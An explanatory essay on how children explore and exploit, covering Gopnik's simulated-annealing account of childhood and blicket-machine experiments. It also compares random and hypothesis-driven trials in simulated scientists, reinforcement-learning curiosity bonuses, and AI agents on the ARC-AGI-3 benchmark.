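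The trend may also stop or disappear in some settings. Rawlings, Flynn and Kendal (2026), in *It's not who you know*, gave English schoolchildren aged 7 to 11 ten tries at getting stickers out of a puzzle box with several tools, entrances and exits. Among the 93 who chose to start without a demonstration, age was unrelated to how many different methods they tried or how much they repeated themselves. However, the stickers gave children who had found a working method good reason to use it again.

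Most of the sessions took place on screens. A child who repeatedly clicks on a picture of a fan sees much the same thing each time, but a real spoon lands differently and makes a different noise each time she drops it. Both would appear as repetition in a log of her actions, although dropping the spoon gives her more to learn from.

Only Pelz and Kidd's data include two-year-olds, and many of the youngest children they tested aren't in the results. They tested 132 children and excluded 27, mostly because they didn't play for five minutes. The average age was 56.2 months before these exclusions and 62.0 months afterwards, so the excluded children had an average age of

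$$\frac{132\times56.2-105\times62.0}{27}\approx34\text{ months},$$

or two years and ten months. The toddlers who remained were those willing to stay with a tablet for five minutes, and they may have been more inclined than others to keep doing the same thing.

*Sampling statistics are like story creation* records how toddlers, averaging 21 months old, played with real toys. Each played with a parent for ten minutes in a room with 32 objects. The toddlers chose a few toys very often and most toys rarely. They tended to return to a toy several times in a short period, then leave it for a long time. Their choices were connected, so they were probably not picking toys at random. But the parents were also choosing toys, and without older children for comparison, we can't tell whether this pattern changes with age.

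## Is childhood a period of wide search?

Much of this research draws on the idea that childhood as a whole is a period of wide search. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik (2020) argues that humans evolved a long, protected childhood partly because it let them explore before they had to be efficient. If she is right, many of a toddler's seemingly wasted trials are part of a search whose benefits appear only years later.

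### Why exploring might come first

Gopnik starts from the claim that exploring and exploiting compete. Acting efficiently requires focusing attention, planning and suppressing stray impulses, and she thinks these abilities make it harder to notice other possibilities.

Exploring is usually more useful early on, when a learner has the most to find out and the most time left to use it. A girl who discovers a better way to dig up roots at five can use it for decades, while her grandmother could use the same discovery for only a few years.

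But a child who is exploring isn't getting much food, so somebody has to feed and protect her. Humans do this for an unusually long time. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of seven, whereas children in forager societies take at least 15 years. Children also need a lot of food. At rest, a four-year-old's brain uses more than 60 per cent of her calories, compared with about 20 per cent in an adult. Fathers, grandmothers and other helpers share the work of providing for children.

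Gopnik concludes that evolution could assign wide search and focused action to different stages of one life. Honeybees divide the work between individuals, with some scouting and others collecting. This division lets some individuals benefit from others' exploring without doing their share. Humans avoid this problem because the child who explores grows up to be the adult who benefits.

A long childhood spent exploring makes sense only if the environment varies enough. Chickens hatch with narrow but well-developed skills and mature quickly, which works well in a predictable environment. Gopnik thinks humans faced more variety, at first perhaps because the climate kept changing, and later because they moved around and altered their surroundings.

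The argument shows that evolution could have worked this way. We still need evidence that young children search more widely than adults, and that they do so because it helped their ancestors.

### Starting hot and cooling down

Gopnik's slogan for the theory is that childhood is evolution's way of performing simulated annealing. Computer scientists use this method to search through many possible solutions. They named it after the practice of heating metal and letting it cool.

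The program starts with one solution and tries a small random change. If the change is an improvement, the program keeps it. If it makes things worse by an amount $L$, the program still keeps it with probability

$$P(\text{accept})=e^{-L/T},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the program accepts a loss of 1 about 61 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, it does so only 0.7 per cent of the time.

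Accepting losses can help a program reach a better solution. Suppose five solutions in a row score 5, 4, 3, 6 and 9, and the program starts at the 5 and can move only to a neighbour. If it accepts only improvements, it never leaves the 5, because the only neighbour is worse. To reach the 9, it has to accept two losses of 1 in a row. When it tries those two moves, it accepts both 37 per cent of the time at a temperature of 2, but only about once in 22,000 times at a temperature of 0.2.

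A hot search has trouble staying at the 9, though. Stepping back down to the 6 is a loss of 3, which the program accepts 22 per cent of the time at a temperature of 2. At 0.2, it almost never does. So the program starts hot so that it can leave the 5, then cools so that it stays at the 9.

Psychologists who describe childhood as a period of wide search sometimes mean different kinds of search. A child can search through actions, such as pressing different buttons, or through explanations of how a machine works. Over years, she can also search through ways of learning, such as how much attention to pay to things she is unsure about. She might search widely in one of these and narrowly in another, so evidence about one isn't necessarily evidence about the others.

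### Learning an unusual rule

The best-known evidence concerns explanations. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014), in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, showed four- and five-year-olds and university students a machine that lit up and played music when the right objects, called "blickets", were on it. Most people assume that each blicket works by itself. The study tested who would learn that this machine needed two blickets to turn on.

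An experimenter first put three objects on the machine, singly and in pairs. For some participants, two of the objects each set it off alone. For others, it went off only when those two were on it together. Everyone then saw the same events with three new objects, D, E and F. Neither D nor E set off the machine alone, but D and F together did. Someone who thinks one blicket is enough should conclude that F is a blicket and D isn't, while someone who has learned that the machine needs two should conclude that D and F both are.

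In the first experiment, children who had seen the combination rule called D a blicket 66 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for adults. In the second, with new participants, the figures were 92 and 25 per cent. The researchers also asked this second group to choose objects to make the machine go. Of the 25 children, 21 chose more than one object, but only 10 of the 28 adults did. None of the 25 children who had seen single objects work chose more than one, so the children weren't just adding objects regardless of what they had seen.

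Adults were also reluctant when the task involved flowers instead of machines. Another 27 students saw similar evidence about flowers that made a toy bear sneeze, and none concluded that the flower corresponding to D was one of the causes.

Gopnik, O’Grady and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, filled in the ages between, with about 30 children per age group seeing the combination rule:

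| Age | Called D a blicket after seeing the combination rule |
|---|---|
| 4 | 92% |
| 6 to 7 | 56% |
| 9 to 11 | 60% |
| 12 to 14 | 28% |
| Adults | 25% |

Researchers found the same difference between preschoolers and adults in low-income families in Peru, so it isn't peculiar to the children of Berkeley.

In one study, toddlers also outperformed three-year-olds. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* (Gopnik, Griffiths and Lucas, 2015) describes a machine that played music for two matching blocks but not for two different ones, or the other way round. Children aged 18 to 30 months learned which kind of pair to use, but three-year-olds did no better than chance, apparently because they had come to expect individual objects to make machines go.

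These experiments show what young children will believe but not what they will try, because an adult chose all the evidence. The researchers also picked rules that go against adults' expectations. Those expectations would have helped if the machine had followed the usual rule. Gopnik acknowledges that adults almost always do better than children on laboratory tasks and treats these results as informative exceptions.

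### A hot search or weak beliefs?

A four-year-old may accept the combination rule because she searches widely, or because she hasn't seen enough machines to have a strong opinion. In the second case she has a weak prior, meaning that before seeing any evidence she doesn't think one rule much likelier than the other. Lucas and colleagues fitted a model to the answers and found that it needed very different priors for children and adults. Adults were nearly certain that one blicket was enough, while children allowed for a much wider range of rules. But they write that a hot search would give almost the same results in their experiments, so the researchers can't tell which explanation is right.

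A simplified calculation shows where the two explanations differ. Suppose that each event a learner sees is four times as likely under the combination rule as under the usual one. A high temperature flattens the differences between explanations, including differences due to evidence. After $n$ events, the odds in favour of the combination rule are

$$\text{odds}=\left(\text{prior odds}\times4^n\right)^{1/T}.$$

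The table compares three learners. "Cool" means a temperature of 1, which is ordinary probability, and "hot" means 3.

| Learner | Belief in the combination rule at the start | After one event | After four events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior against it, cool | 5% | 17% | 93% |
| No prior preference, cool | 50% | 80% | 99.6% |
| Strong prior against it, hot | 27% | 37% | 70% |

The learner with no prior preference quickly becomes sure. The hot learner is more open to the unusual rule than a cool learner with the same prior, but she stays unsure even when the evidence is good. Researchers could test for this difference by giving children plenty of evidence and asking them several times. A hot learner should keep changing her answer, while a learner who began with weak beliefs should settle. Researchers could also use a rule about which adults have no expectations. If weak beliefs fully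 explain children's openness, adults should be just as open-minded about that rule.

In this simple model, a high temperature can only pull beliefs towards 50 per cent, so it can't make a child favour the combination rule if an adult with the same prior and evidence favours the usual one. Yet most of the children acted on the combination rule and most of the adults didn't. Weak beliefs explain this difference more easily, unless the adults searched so narrowly that they never considered the combination rule.

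As evidence against this, Gopnik and colleagues note that children who had no training with the machine also preferred the usual rule, so they weren't neutral at the start. But their preference may still have been weaker than adults', since a child who thinks the usual rule is 60 per cent likely and an adult who thinks it is 95 per cent likely would both prefer it.

Teenagers are harder to account for with the weak-belief explanation. In the 2017 study, Gopnik and colleagues also told people about two dolls who either played on risky-looking toys or avoided them, then asked why. Western adults tend to explain such behaviour by personality ("she's brave") even when the evidence favours the situation ("the trampoline is safe"). With no evidence either way, four-year-olds gave an average of 0.93 situation explanations out of a possible two, adults 0.38 and 12- to 14-year-olds 0.24. The teenagers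 started with a strong preference for personality, but when the evidence favoured the situation, they gave more situation explanations than adults or six-year-olds did.

Weak beliefs can't explain that. A high temperature might, but the teenagers may also have paid more attention to the evidence because it was about other people. When the evidence was about the machine, children of the same age were as hard to persuade as adults. Gopnik and colleagues suggest that adolescence may be an extra round of annealing for social matters. Computer scientists sometimes reheat a search, but a theory that allows reheating at any age and in any subject will fit almost any result. To test the theory, researchers would have to predict at what age and in what subject flexibility will return.

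### From age five to fifty-five

Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison between development and annealing in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*. They analysed data from 281 people aged 5 to 55 who had played the game with a grid of 64 tiles. Most of the 150 new participants were adolescents. The other data came from the experiments by Meder, Eric Schulz and their colleagues described earlier, so the results for children aren't an independent check on those experiments.

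For each player, the researchers estimated the same three numbers as in the study by Eric Schulz and his colleagues. Generalisation from one tile to its neighbours increased until about age 13. The weight on uncertainty fell until about age nine, and randomness fell until about age eight. None of the three clearly changed after those ages.

The researchers then treated each combination of these three numbers as a way of playing the game. They simulated a million combinations, scored each by its average reward, and used several search programs to look for the best one. The programs started from the estimates for the five- and six-year-olds and gradually cooled. In the best-performing program, the numbers changed quickly at first and then levelled off, much as people's do with age.

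On this account, the search for a good way of playing narrows with age, and randomness in choosing tiles is only one part of what changes. Older players also resembled one another more than younger ones did, as we'd expect if children try many approaches and then converge on a few good ones.

From about age 14, people's development diverged from the program's. Adults ended up generalising less and giving less weight to uncertainty than the program did, though they scored about as well. Giron and colleagues suggest that the program's solution may take more mental effort than it is worth.

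Some of the similarity was also to be expected, because the programs started where the youngest children were and moved towards higher scores, and older people score higher. Many kinds of learning and growth are fast at first and slow down later, whether or not they involve random jumps. To find out whether a child tries one approach after another, researchers would have to test her repeatedly over several years. Giron and colleagues tested each person at only one age, and they point out that repeated testing would make it hard to separate development from practice at the game.

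The young children's play gives less support to the idea of wide search. They opened more tiles than adults, but the best reward they found was usually lower. Their average reward even fell towards the end of a round, when they could have gone back to good tiles. Five- and six-year-olds chose tiles next to the last one more often than they would have by chance, and the share of distant jumps hardly changed with age. This fits poorly with the annealing account, in which search starts hot to get away from the nearest good solution.

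A strategy that loses stickers over the game's 25 choices might still teach a child something useful about the world, so the result may understate the value of what children do. But this doesn't make the result evidence for the theory. Young children may explore a lot and not yet be very good at it.

### Children from unpredictable homes

If protection allows children to explore, children with less of it should explore less. Some animal research fits this. Young rats approach a signal they have learned comes before a shock, especially when their mother is present, while adult rats avoid it. Gopnik reports that researchers recently found a similar effect of a parent's presence in preschoolers. Because experimenters can control whether the mother is present, these studies are better evidence about cause than comparisons between families.

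Xu, Harms and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration*, compared families. They asked 10- to 13-year-olds, for example, whether their parents were often late to pick them up, whether they had moved a lot and whether they had ever worried about having enough to eat. The children then played a game with two machines. A computer made the first four choices, three from one machine and one from the other, and the child then made either one choice or six. The child's first choice counted as exploration if it was the machine the computer had chosen only once.

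Children who reported more unpredictability explored less, both in the laboratory (78 children) and in an online replication (84). The difference was small. When reported unpredictability was one standard deviation higher, the share of exploratory choices was about 2 percentage points lower in the laboratory, where the average was 52 per cent, and 5 points lower online, where it was 48 per cent. The link was clearest in games with six choices, where children could still use what they found out. Children who reported more unpredictability also tended to repeat a familiar choice even when it gave a smaller reward.

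But the same children explored as much as others in an apple-picking game where they had to decide when to move to a new tree. Parents' reports of bad events in their children's lives didn't predict exploration either. Perhaps exploration depends on how a child experiences her home. Or perhaps children who dislike uncertainty also notice and remember it more. Xu and colleagues took account of family income, memory and either anxiety or stress. They also found that most children who reported high unpredictability did so about only one part of their lives, so they weren't calling everything unstable. Even so, parents and children share genes as well as a home, and a questionnaire can't separate the effects of the two.

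If unpredictable homes do reduce exploration, the reason may be a sensible response to experience that has little to do with an evolved life plan. A child who has learned that adults break promises may reasonably expect that what she finds out today won't be true tomorrow. But a child who expects things to change might also check on them more often, like the player who occasionally tries the worst monster in case it has improved. The theory is incomplete without an account of how often things must change before exploring stops being worthwhile.

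A study of younger children found a different pattern. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 243 families with a preschooler for *Family context, directed and random exploration profiles, and child socioemotional functioning*. Of these families, 70 per cent received public assistance. Two years later, when the children were nearly seven on average, they played a game in which a bird looked for cherries in three trees. One tree had cherries 70 per cent of the time and the others 15 per cent each. Halfway through the 120 turns, the best tree changed without warning.

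The researchers sorted the children into three groups by how they played. About half explored mainly by choosing trees they were unsure about. About a third balanced exploring and exploiting and won the most cherries. The remaining children, roughly one in seven, chose more randomly and won the fewest. Their families tended to receive more public assistance than families of children who explored in a directed way, but earned income made no clear difference. Teachers reported the most attention problems in the random group.

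In one study, children from less secure homes stuck with what they knew, and in the other they chose more haphazardly. Li and colleagues had tentatively predicted that hardship would lead to more exploitation, more random exploration or both, because they regard each as part of a "fast" way of life suited to a dangerous world. This prediction is so broad that few results could contradict it. It is also unclear whether the random group was exploring, because inattention can produce a high temperature too. The group had fewer than 30 children, and the researchers measured exploration only once, so they couldn't tell whether it changed when family circumstances did.

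### A side effect that is sometimes useful

The attention problems in that group suggest that young children may search widely because they have trouble focusing. The front part of the brain, which helps people focus and plan, matures slowly. Until it does, children are distractible and impulsive, and a distractible person sometimes finds things that a focused one misses. Gopnik describes this immaturity as an advantage for learning, but it could be a side effect of slow growth that is occasionally useful.

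There is good evidence that focus has drawbacks. When researchers interfered with frontal areas of adults' brains using a weak electric current, the adults gave a wider range of answers on a task that called for many ideas. Young children are better than older children and adults at remembering things they weren't supposed to be attending to. They are also better at imagining new uses for a tool, though worse at making useful new tools, which takes planning as well as imagination. These findings show that weak control can help, but not that evolution kept control weak for that reason.

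If wide search is only a side effect, it should occur whether or not children can gain anything from it. Some of it does, as when the four- and five-year-olds in Liquin and Gopnik's game kept trying losing blocks after the experimenter told them the rule. But preschoolers choosing between paper boxes explored more when they could use what they found. Distraction alone wouldn't produce that difference, though it seems to have contributed to their exploration.

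Ignorance may explain some of the rest. Liquin and Gopnik point out that any sensible learner explores more when she knows less, and a child knows less than an adult about almost everything. She could therefore follow the same policy as her parents and still explore far more than they do. *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures* reports that the evidence on children's willingness to try alternatives is conflicting, probably because researchers have used different tasks and measures.

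*Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* offers one explanation for the conflict: children seem flexible when they have no prior knowledge or explicit rules to go by, and less flexible when they do. This fits the weak-belief explanation well. It also fits the records of play, where most of the younger children who repeated themselves had just seen an adult demonstrate the toy. The paper also suggests that slow-maturing control may be useful because it makes children conservative, which helps them acquire basics such as language. Researchers have therefore credited the same immaturity with helping children by making them both more open-minded and more conservative.

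### Does any of this tell us about evolution?

An experiment that compares four-year-olds with students can show that they differ, but not why evolution produced the difference. Gopnik herself mentions other possibilities. Humans may have evolved a longer childhood for an unrelated reason, and the extra time to grow may then have allowed a bigger brain. Or the bigger brain may have come first and needed longer to develop. Other researchers think children need the time to learn hunting and gathering from adults, or to learn to get along with many different carers.

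Among birds, mammals and even some insects, species with longer childhoods and more parental care tend to have larger brains for their body size and to rely more on learning. Within one butterfly species, the cabbage white, individuals that rely more on learning also develop more slowly and have fewer young. But a long childhood could go with learning because it leaves time for practice or teaching, even if the young search no more widely than adults.

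The timing of exploration is a better test. According to *The ontogeny of exploratory object manipulation behaviour in wild orangutans*, young orangutans explore objects most at about two years old, and hardly at all by the time they are weaned, between seven and eight and a half. Nearly all the exploring happens while the mother is still providing milk, which fits Gopnik's theory. But exploration starts to fall at least five years before weaning, so the end of her care can't trigger the decline. In Giron and colleagues' game, too, children's randomness and interest in uncertainty had levelled off by about nine, and children in forager societies depend on adults for at least six years after that age. Growing knowledge or self-control would explain such an early decline more easily than the loss of protection.

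## Random and chosen trials in models and AI agents

Researchers can use simulations to test whether wide, unplanned trying is a good way to learn, though not to explain why human childhood is so long. They can start many identical learners in the same artificial world, give them different ways of choosing trials, and compare what they have learned at the end. The learners that chose at random did best in one such world, but in others a learner that acts at random may never find anything worth learning.

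### Simulated scientists

In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated groups of scientists deciding which experiment to run next. They circulated the paper in 2022 and published it in a journal in 2026.

The simulated scientists, or agents, are small programs that study objects with 20 or 100 measurable features. The objects might be members of an alien species that differ in height, weight and brain size. They form 2, 10 or 30 clusters. To run an experiment, an agent fixes one feature, for example by looking for an alien of a certain height, and records the others. Its theory is a neural network that compresses all the features into three or six numbers and then rebuilds the features from those numbers. The smaller the errors, the better the theory. The agents also share data or theories with each other.

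The researchers ran 9,060 simulations with seven ways of choosing experiments. They measured each theory's error twice, on the data the agents had collected and on samples from the whole world. The table gives the average difference from agents that chose at random, so a negative number means a smaller error:

| How agents chose the next experiment | Error on their own data | Error on the whole world |
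|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 |
| Far from all earlier data (novelty) | +158 | +262 |
| Near data that their theory explained badly and another agent's theory predicted differently | −282 | +582 |
| Near data that their theory explained badly (falsification) | −276 | +657 |
| Near data on which two agents' theories disagreed | −405 | +667 |
| Near data that their theory explained well and another agent's theory predicted differently | −431 | +720 |
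| Near data that their theory explained well (confirmation) | −433 | +1,228 |

The agents that looked for confirmation had the theories that fitted their own data best and the world worst. Dubova calls this an "illusion of progress" in the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026). The programs don't feel confident, but a human scientist can check a theory only against the data she has, so she would see how well it fitted those data and not how poorly it fitted the world. Even trying to prove a theory wrong led to worse theories than choosing trials at random.

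Agents guided by theories collected a narrow range of data, and the range shrank over time. Novelty seekers collected varied data, but much of it was atypical. Dubova and colleagues ran more simulations to check whether novelty might still help at the very start. There was little difference early on, but random choice was clearly ahead by the time a group had made 60 observations. Giving the agents good theories to begin with, by training each on up to 100 random observations, didn't help either.

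Real researchers have made the same mistake. In a comment on a blog post about the model, a reader called Sandro describes two camps of economists who disagreed about whether people play games as the theory of Nash equilibrium predicts. Each camp ran experiments that supported its own view, because each picked the kind of game in which its view held. Some researchers eventually proposed testing the theory on randomly selected games.

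### A good test of the wrong idea

In the first section, a child learned more by pressing one lever than by pressing both. These results differ from that example because the child already had the right answer on her list of explanations.

Suppose instead that a toy has a slider, and a child believes that the sound gets steadily louder from one end to the other. The best way to test this is to try the two ends, where the difference should be greatest. In fact, the loudness at position $x$, from 0 to 1, is $4x(1-x)$, so the toy is loudest in the middle and silent at both ends. She tries the ends, hears nothing, and concludes that the slider does nothing, which fits all her data. A child who moved the slider at random would hear something nearly every time.

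The simulated scientists were probably in a similar position, because a theory made of three or six numbers can't fully describe 30 clusters in 100 dimensions. An agent that chose experiments by its theory was therefore relying on something at least partly wrong. Dubova and colleagues acknowledge that choosing data cleverly can speed up learning, but only when the learner already understands the problem fairly well. Toddlers often don't, which is a reason to expect some of their unplanned trials to be useful.

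One good objection to the model, though, is that the researchers scored theories on samples from the whole world, and random choice collects data much like those samples. Part of random choice's advantage therefore comes from how they defined success. They acknowledge that a group whose members each understood one region well would have scored badly.

Another objection is that the agents already knew which features they could measure, and every experiment was equally easy to run. Jessica (2022) points out in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, on the blog where Sandro commented, that nobody can sample at random from a space without some idea of what is in it. Marina Dubova replied that perfectly random experiments are probably impossible, and that she and her co-authors had expected falsification to perform best. This is less of a problem for a toddler in a playroom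 than for a scientist, because the room limits what the toddler can try.

An essay in The Transmitter makes a stronger case for hypotheses. The space of possible experiments is vast, and scientists without a clear question tend to do something close to what they did last, which the essay calls "random walk science". After 100 steps of equal length in random directions, a walker is typically only about 10 steps from where she started. In the simulations, by contrast, an agent choosing at random could jump anywhere. Young children may be closer to the random walk, since five- and six-year-olds chose neighbouring tiles on the grid more often than expected by chance.

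Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, checked whether the result depended on the artificial world. Dubova was a co-author, so this wasn't an independent test. They replaced the clusters with four established models of human behaviour, including one of how people choose between gambles, and they replaced the neural networks with a standard statistical method. Each simulated researcher began with ten evenly spaced experiments and ran 500 more.

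Four deliberate strategies were each compared with random choice on each of the four models. The deliberate strategy did better in one of the 16 comparisons, worse in eight and about equally well in seven. It did better when falsification was used in the gambling task, where it reduced the error by about 2 per cent.

The strategy most like a child's hypothesis test was to run the experiment on which two theories disagreed most. It did worse than random choice every time, and in one task its error was 37 per cent higher. But both theories were simplifications of the true model, so the learner was choosing between two wrong answers. The sets of possible experiments were also small. The object-sorting task, for example, had four factors with eight levels each, or 4,096 possible experiments, and a learner can sample a set that size well with 500 random trials.

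### Ten choices in a row

Random trials are much less useful when a reward comes only at the end of a long sequence. Suppose a robot is in a maze with ten junctions, and at each one it can go left or right. A wrong turn takes it back to the start, and the only reward is at the end. If the robot turns at random, its chance of success on each try is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10}=\frac{1}{1{,}024}.$$

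On average it will succeed once in 1,024 tries, and it has a 37 per cent chance of never succeeding in that many tries. With 20 junctions, it would need over a million tries on average.

The robot needs 10 bits of information to identify the right route out of 1,024. If it learns only whether it got the reward, a try gives it about 0.011 bits, because nearly every try rules out just one route.

If the robot can recognize a new junction and remember how it got there, it can repeat the turns that worked and guess at random only at the new junction. About half of its guesses will be wrong, but after a wrong guess it can take the other turn on the next try. It therefore needs six tries on average and never more than 11.

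This makes random trials seem more useful for learning to walk than for finding a distant reward. An infant who takes a step finds out at once whether she is still upright. If a robot gets no feedback until the tenth junction, that feedback doesn't show which of its turns were good.

### Rewards for curiosity

In reinforcement learning, programmers often deal with distant rewards by giving the agent small extra rewards for exploring. These bonuses work in different ways.

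A novelty bonus pays the agent for getting into situations it has rarely been in. A common version is

$$b=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the agent has been in the situation and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus for a fourth visit is half of that for the first, and for a hundredth visit it is a tenth. In the maze, the early junctions soon pay very little, so the agent earns more by going further.

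An agent with a prediction-error bonus tries to predict what will happen next and gets more reward when it is wrong. This works in large worlds where counting visits would be useless because the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same thing twice. The babies who spent more time with a toy that had apparently passed through a wall behaved similarly.

If the maze contained a television showing random static, an agent could collect either bonus forever by standing in front of it, because every picture would be new and unpredictable. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let agents driven by prediction error change the channel. This slowed the agents' learning, though some still reached the goal eventually.

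A learning-progress bonus avoids this by paying the agent for getting better at predicting:

$$b=\text{earlier error}-\text{current error}.$$

Here is what an agent might earn from three objects after playing with each for a while:

| Object | Earlier error | Current error | Prediction-error bonus | Learning-progress bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light switch it has mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drum it is learning to play | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
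| Television showing static | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Prediction error sends the agent to the television, and learning progress sends it to the drum. Expected information gain would ignore the static too.

But an agent can't measure its progress from a single trial, so it has to watch the television for some time before it can tell that it isn't improving. Some of its trials will look like a waste of time to anyone who already knows what static is, but the agent needs them to find out that there is nothing to learn. If children follow their learning progress, as some of the earlier evidence suggests, we should expect them to run trials like this too.

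### Children and agents in the same games

Eliza Kosoy and colleagues began comparing children directly with artificial agents in 2020, in virtual mazes that researchers normally use to train AI. Children mostly followed a path to its end before turning back to try another, which computer scientists call depth-first search. About 90 per cent of the children's choices fitted this pattern when they had no goal, and about 96 per cent did when they were looking for something. So even children who were free to wander did not choose their paths at random. But a child who keeps going until she hits a wall will make many of the same choices, so the match doesn't prove that the children were searching systematically.

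In 2022, Kosoy and colleagues turned the blicket machine into a computer game in which children and agents chose the tests themselves. The children's choices differed significantly from the most informative ones, which is consistent with the experiments with springs and switches.

In 2025, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models, the programs behind chatbots, a text version of the blicket game. The models were good at finding objects that worked alone but worse at discovering that a machine needed a combination. Lucas and colleagues had found the same bias in adults. This makes sense if the bias comes from experience, because language models learn from text written mostly by adults.

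The experiment with the game Crafter, in which adults got into more varied situations than children, also included artificial agents. Lidayan and colleagues compared three measures of exploration with how far people progressed. People who got into more varied situations got further, as did those who gained more control over what happened next, but trying actions that were new in a given situation did not reliably predict progress. For both people and agents, variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while control kept growing. Perhaps it is better to seek variety at first, when almost anything is new, and control later. But these are correlations, and progress can itself increase variety and control, since a player who has built a pickaxe can reach new places and has more control over what happens.

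### Counting every move

A newer set of games makes players pay for wasted trials. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each game is a series of puzzles without instructions, and the player has to find out both the rules and the goal by acting. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), every action counts, whether the player is exploring or carrying out a plan. The score for a level is

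$$\left(\frac{\text{actions in the human baseline}}{\text{actions the agent took}}\right)^2,$$

up to a maximum of 115 per cent. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 200 scores 1 per cent. An agent that explores like a toddler would therefore get almost nothing, even if it solved every level.

A 2025 preview had more lenient rules. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that entries were ranked by the number of levels they completed, and the number of actions only broke ties. An agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a game, which allowed a great deal of trial and error. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI system, which used reinforcement learning, still reached only 12.58 per cent of human efficiency, while people succeeded in most of the games they played.

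Research & Development World reports that the best language model scored 0.50 per cent when the full version came out. Two later models also scored under 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that they often saw which action caused a change but didn't work out the general rule. They also mistook the game for another one they knew from their training. Sometimes they beat a level without learning why, and then couldn't use what had worked. Their trials often gave them useful information, but they drew the wrong conclusions from it. Some of the younger children in the game with six switches had similar trouble.

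Part of the difficulty may also have been seeing the board. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games, which copied the original logic as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored close to zero on the original games, needed a median of 24 steps to beat a level, compared with 23 for people. Its mean was 29 steps, compared with 47 for people. The comparison covers only five games, and people may find text harder than pictures. Still, a model's score on the original games clearly depends on more than how well it explores.

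Memory also made a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories instead of losing them. In one game, no leading model on the official list had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

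Researchers can change a language model's memory and leave everything else alone to see whether the model stops repeating itself, which they can't do with three-year-olds. The result shows how much a poor memory can hinder an otherwise capable learner, though it doesn't show that children repeat themselves because they forget.

By November 2026, the best models had nearly perfect scores. The table compares each model's score in the foundation's standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects, with its best listed score. The figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

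| Model | Standard set-up | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It needed about half as many moves as the human baseline on average, according to Research & Development World. It wrote the rules of each game as short logical statements and used them to plan.

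It also did better when it reasoned for longer. In the standard set-up, it scored 38.6 per cent at a medium level of reasoning, at a cost of $48,090. At the highest level, it scored 62.7 per cent and cost only $26,098, because it needed far fewer moves. Reasoning can therefore replace many trials, at least for a model that already has extensive knowledge of games. The score counts only the moves made, so a model can consider many possible moves before making one without lowering its score.

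The comparison with people isn't completely even, either. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people had one attempt at each game and the same information as the AI. They received about $130 for a session and another $5 for each game they solved. The pay gave them a reason to finish but no reason to save moves, so anyone who enjoyed trying things out could do so without losing money.

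Good results on ordinary puzzles don't guarantee good exploration. The model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, where it had to infer rules from examples it was given, but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to produce its own evidence. The tests also differ in other ways, including how much a model has to remember.

### How the successful agents explore

The agents that do well on these games look much more like scientists than toddlers. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56 per cent on a public leaderboard using an openly available model and a single graphics card. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test a hypothesis about the rules. It then writes down which rules it has confirmed or ruled out, and keeps these notes when its working memory fills up. It has no separate program that has learned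 to explore.

Another agent, Reki, has a simple rule to avoid wasted trials. According to ARC Prize, if clicking on a certain kind of object never changes anything, Reki stops clicking on that kind for the rest of the level. This saves moves but could create a learning trap. If a button works only after the player has picked up a key, an agent that stopped clicking the button earlier won't find out that it now works. A toddler who keeps going back to a button that does nothing wastes many more presses, but she will notice when it starts working.

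Random trials may still be useful in building such agents. The models have already learned from an enormous amount of text, much of it by people who had tried things and written down what happened. An agent that knows about keys, doors and buttons can form sensible hypotheses within a few moves. A one-year-old still has to learn what kinds of things exist before she can form hypotheses about them, so the agents' success is poor evidence about how she should explore.

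### What childhood supplies

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks AI should learn more the way infants do. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that infants learn by trying things, such as waving their hands and moving their eyes, and that nobody shows them which movements to make. He contrasted this with language models, which learn by imitating what people have written.

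Patel replied that children imitate adults a lot, especially when learning their culture's skills. Sutton thought that imitation matters less and depends on trial and error. In another reply, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy pointed out that a zebra can run soon after birth. It hasn't had time to learn this by trial and error, so evolution must have supplied most of the ability. On this view, training on text gives a language model a rough substitute for what animals inherit.

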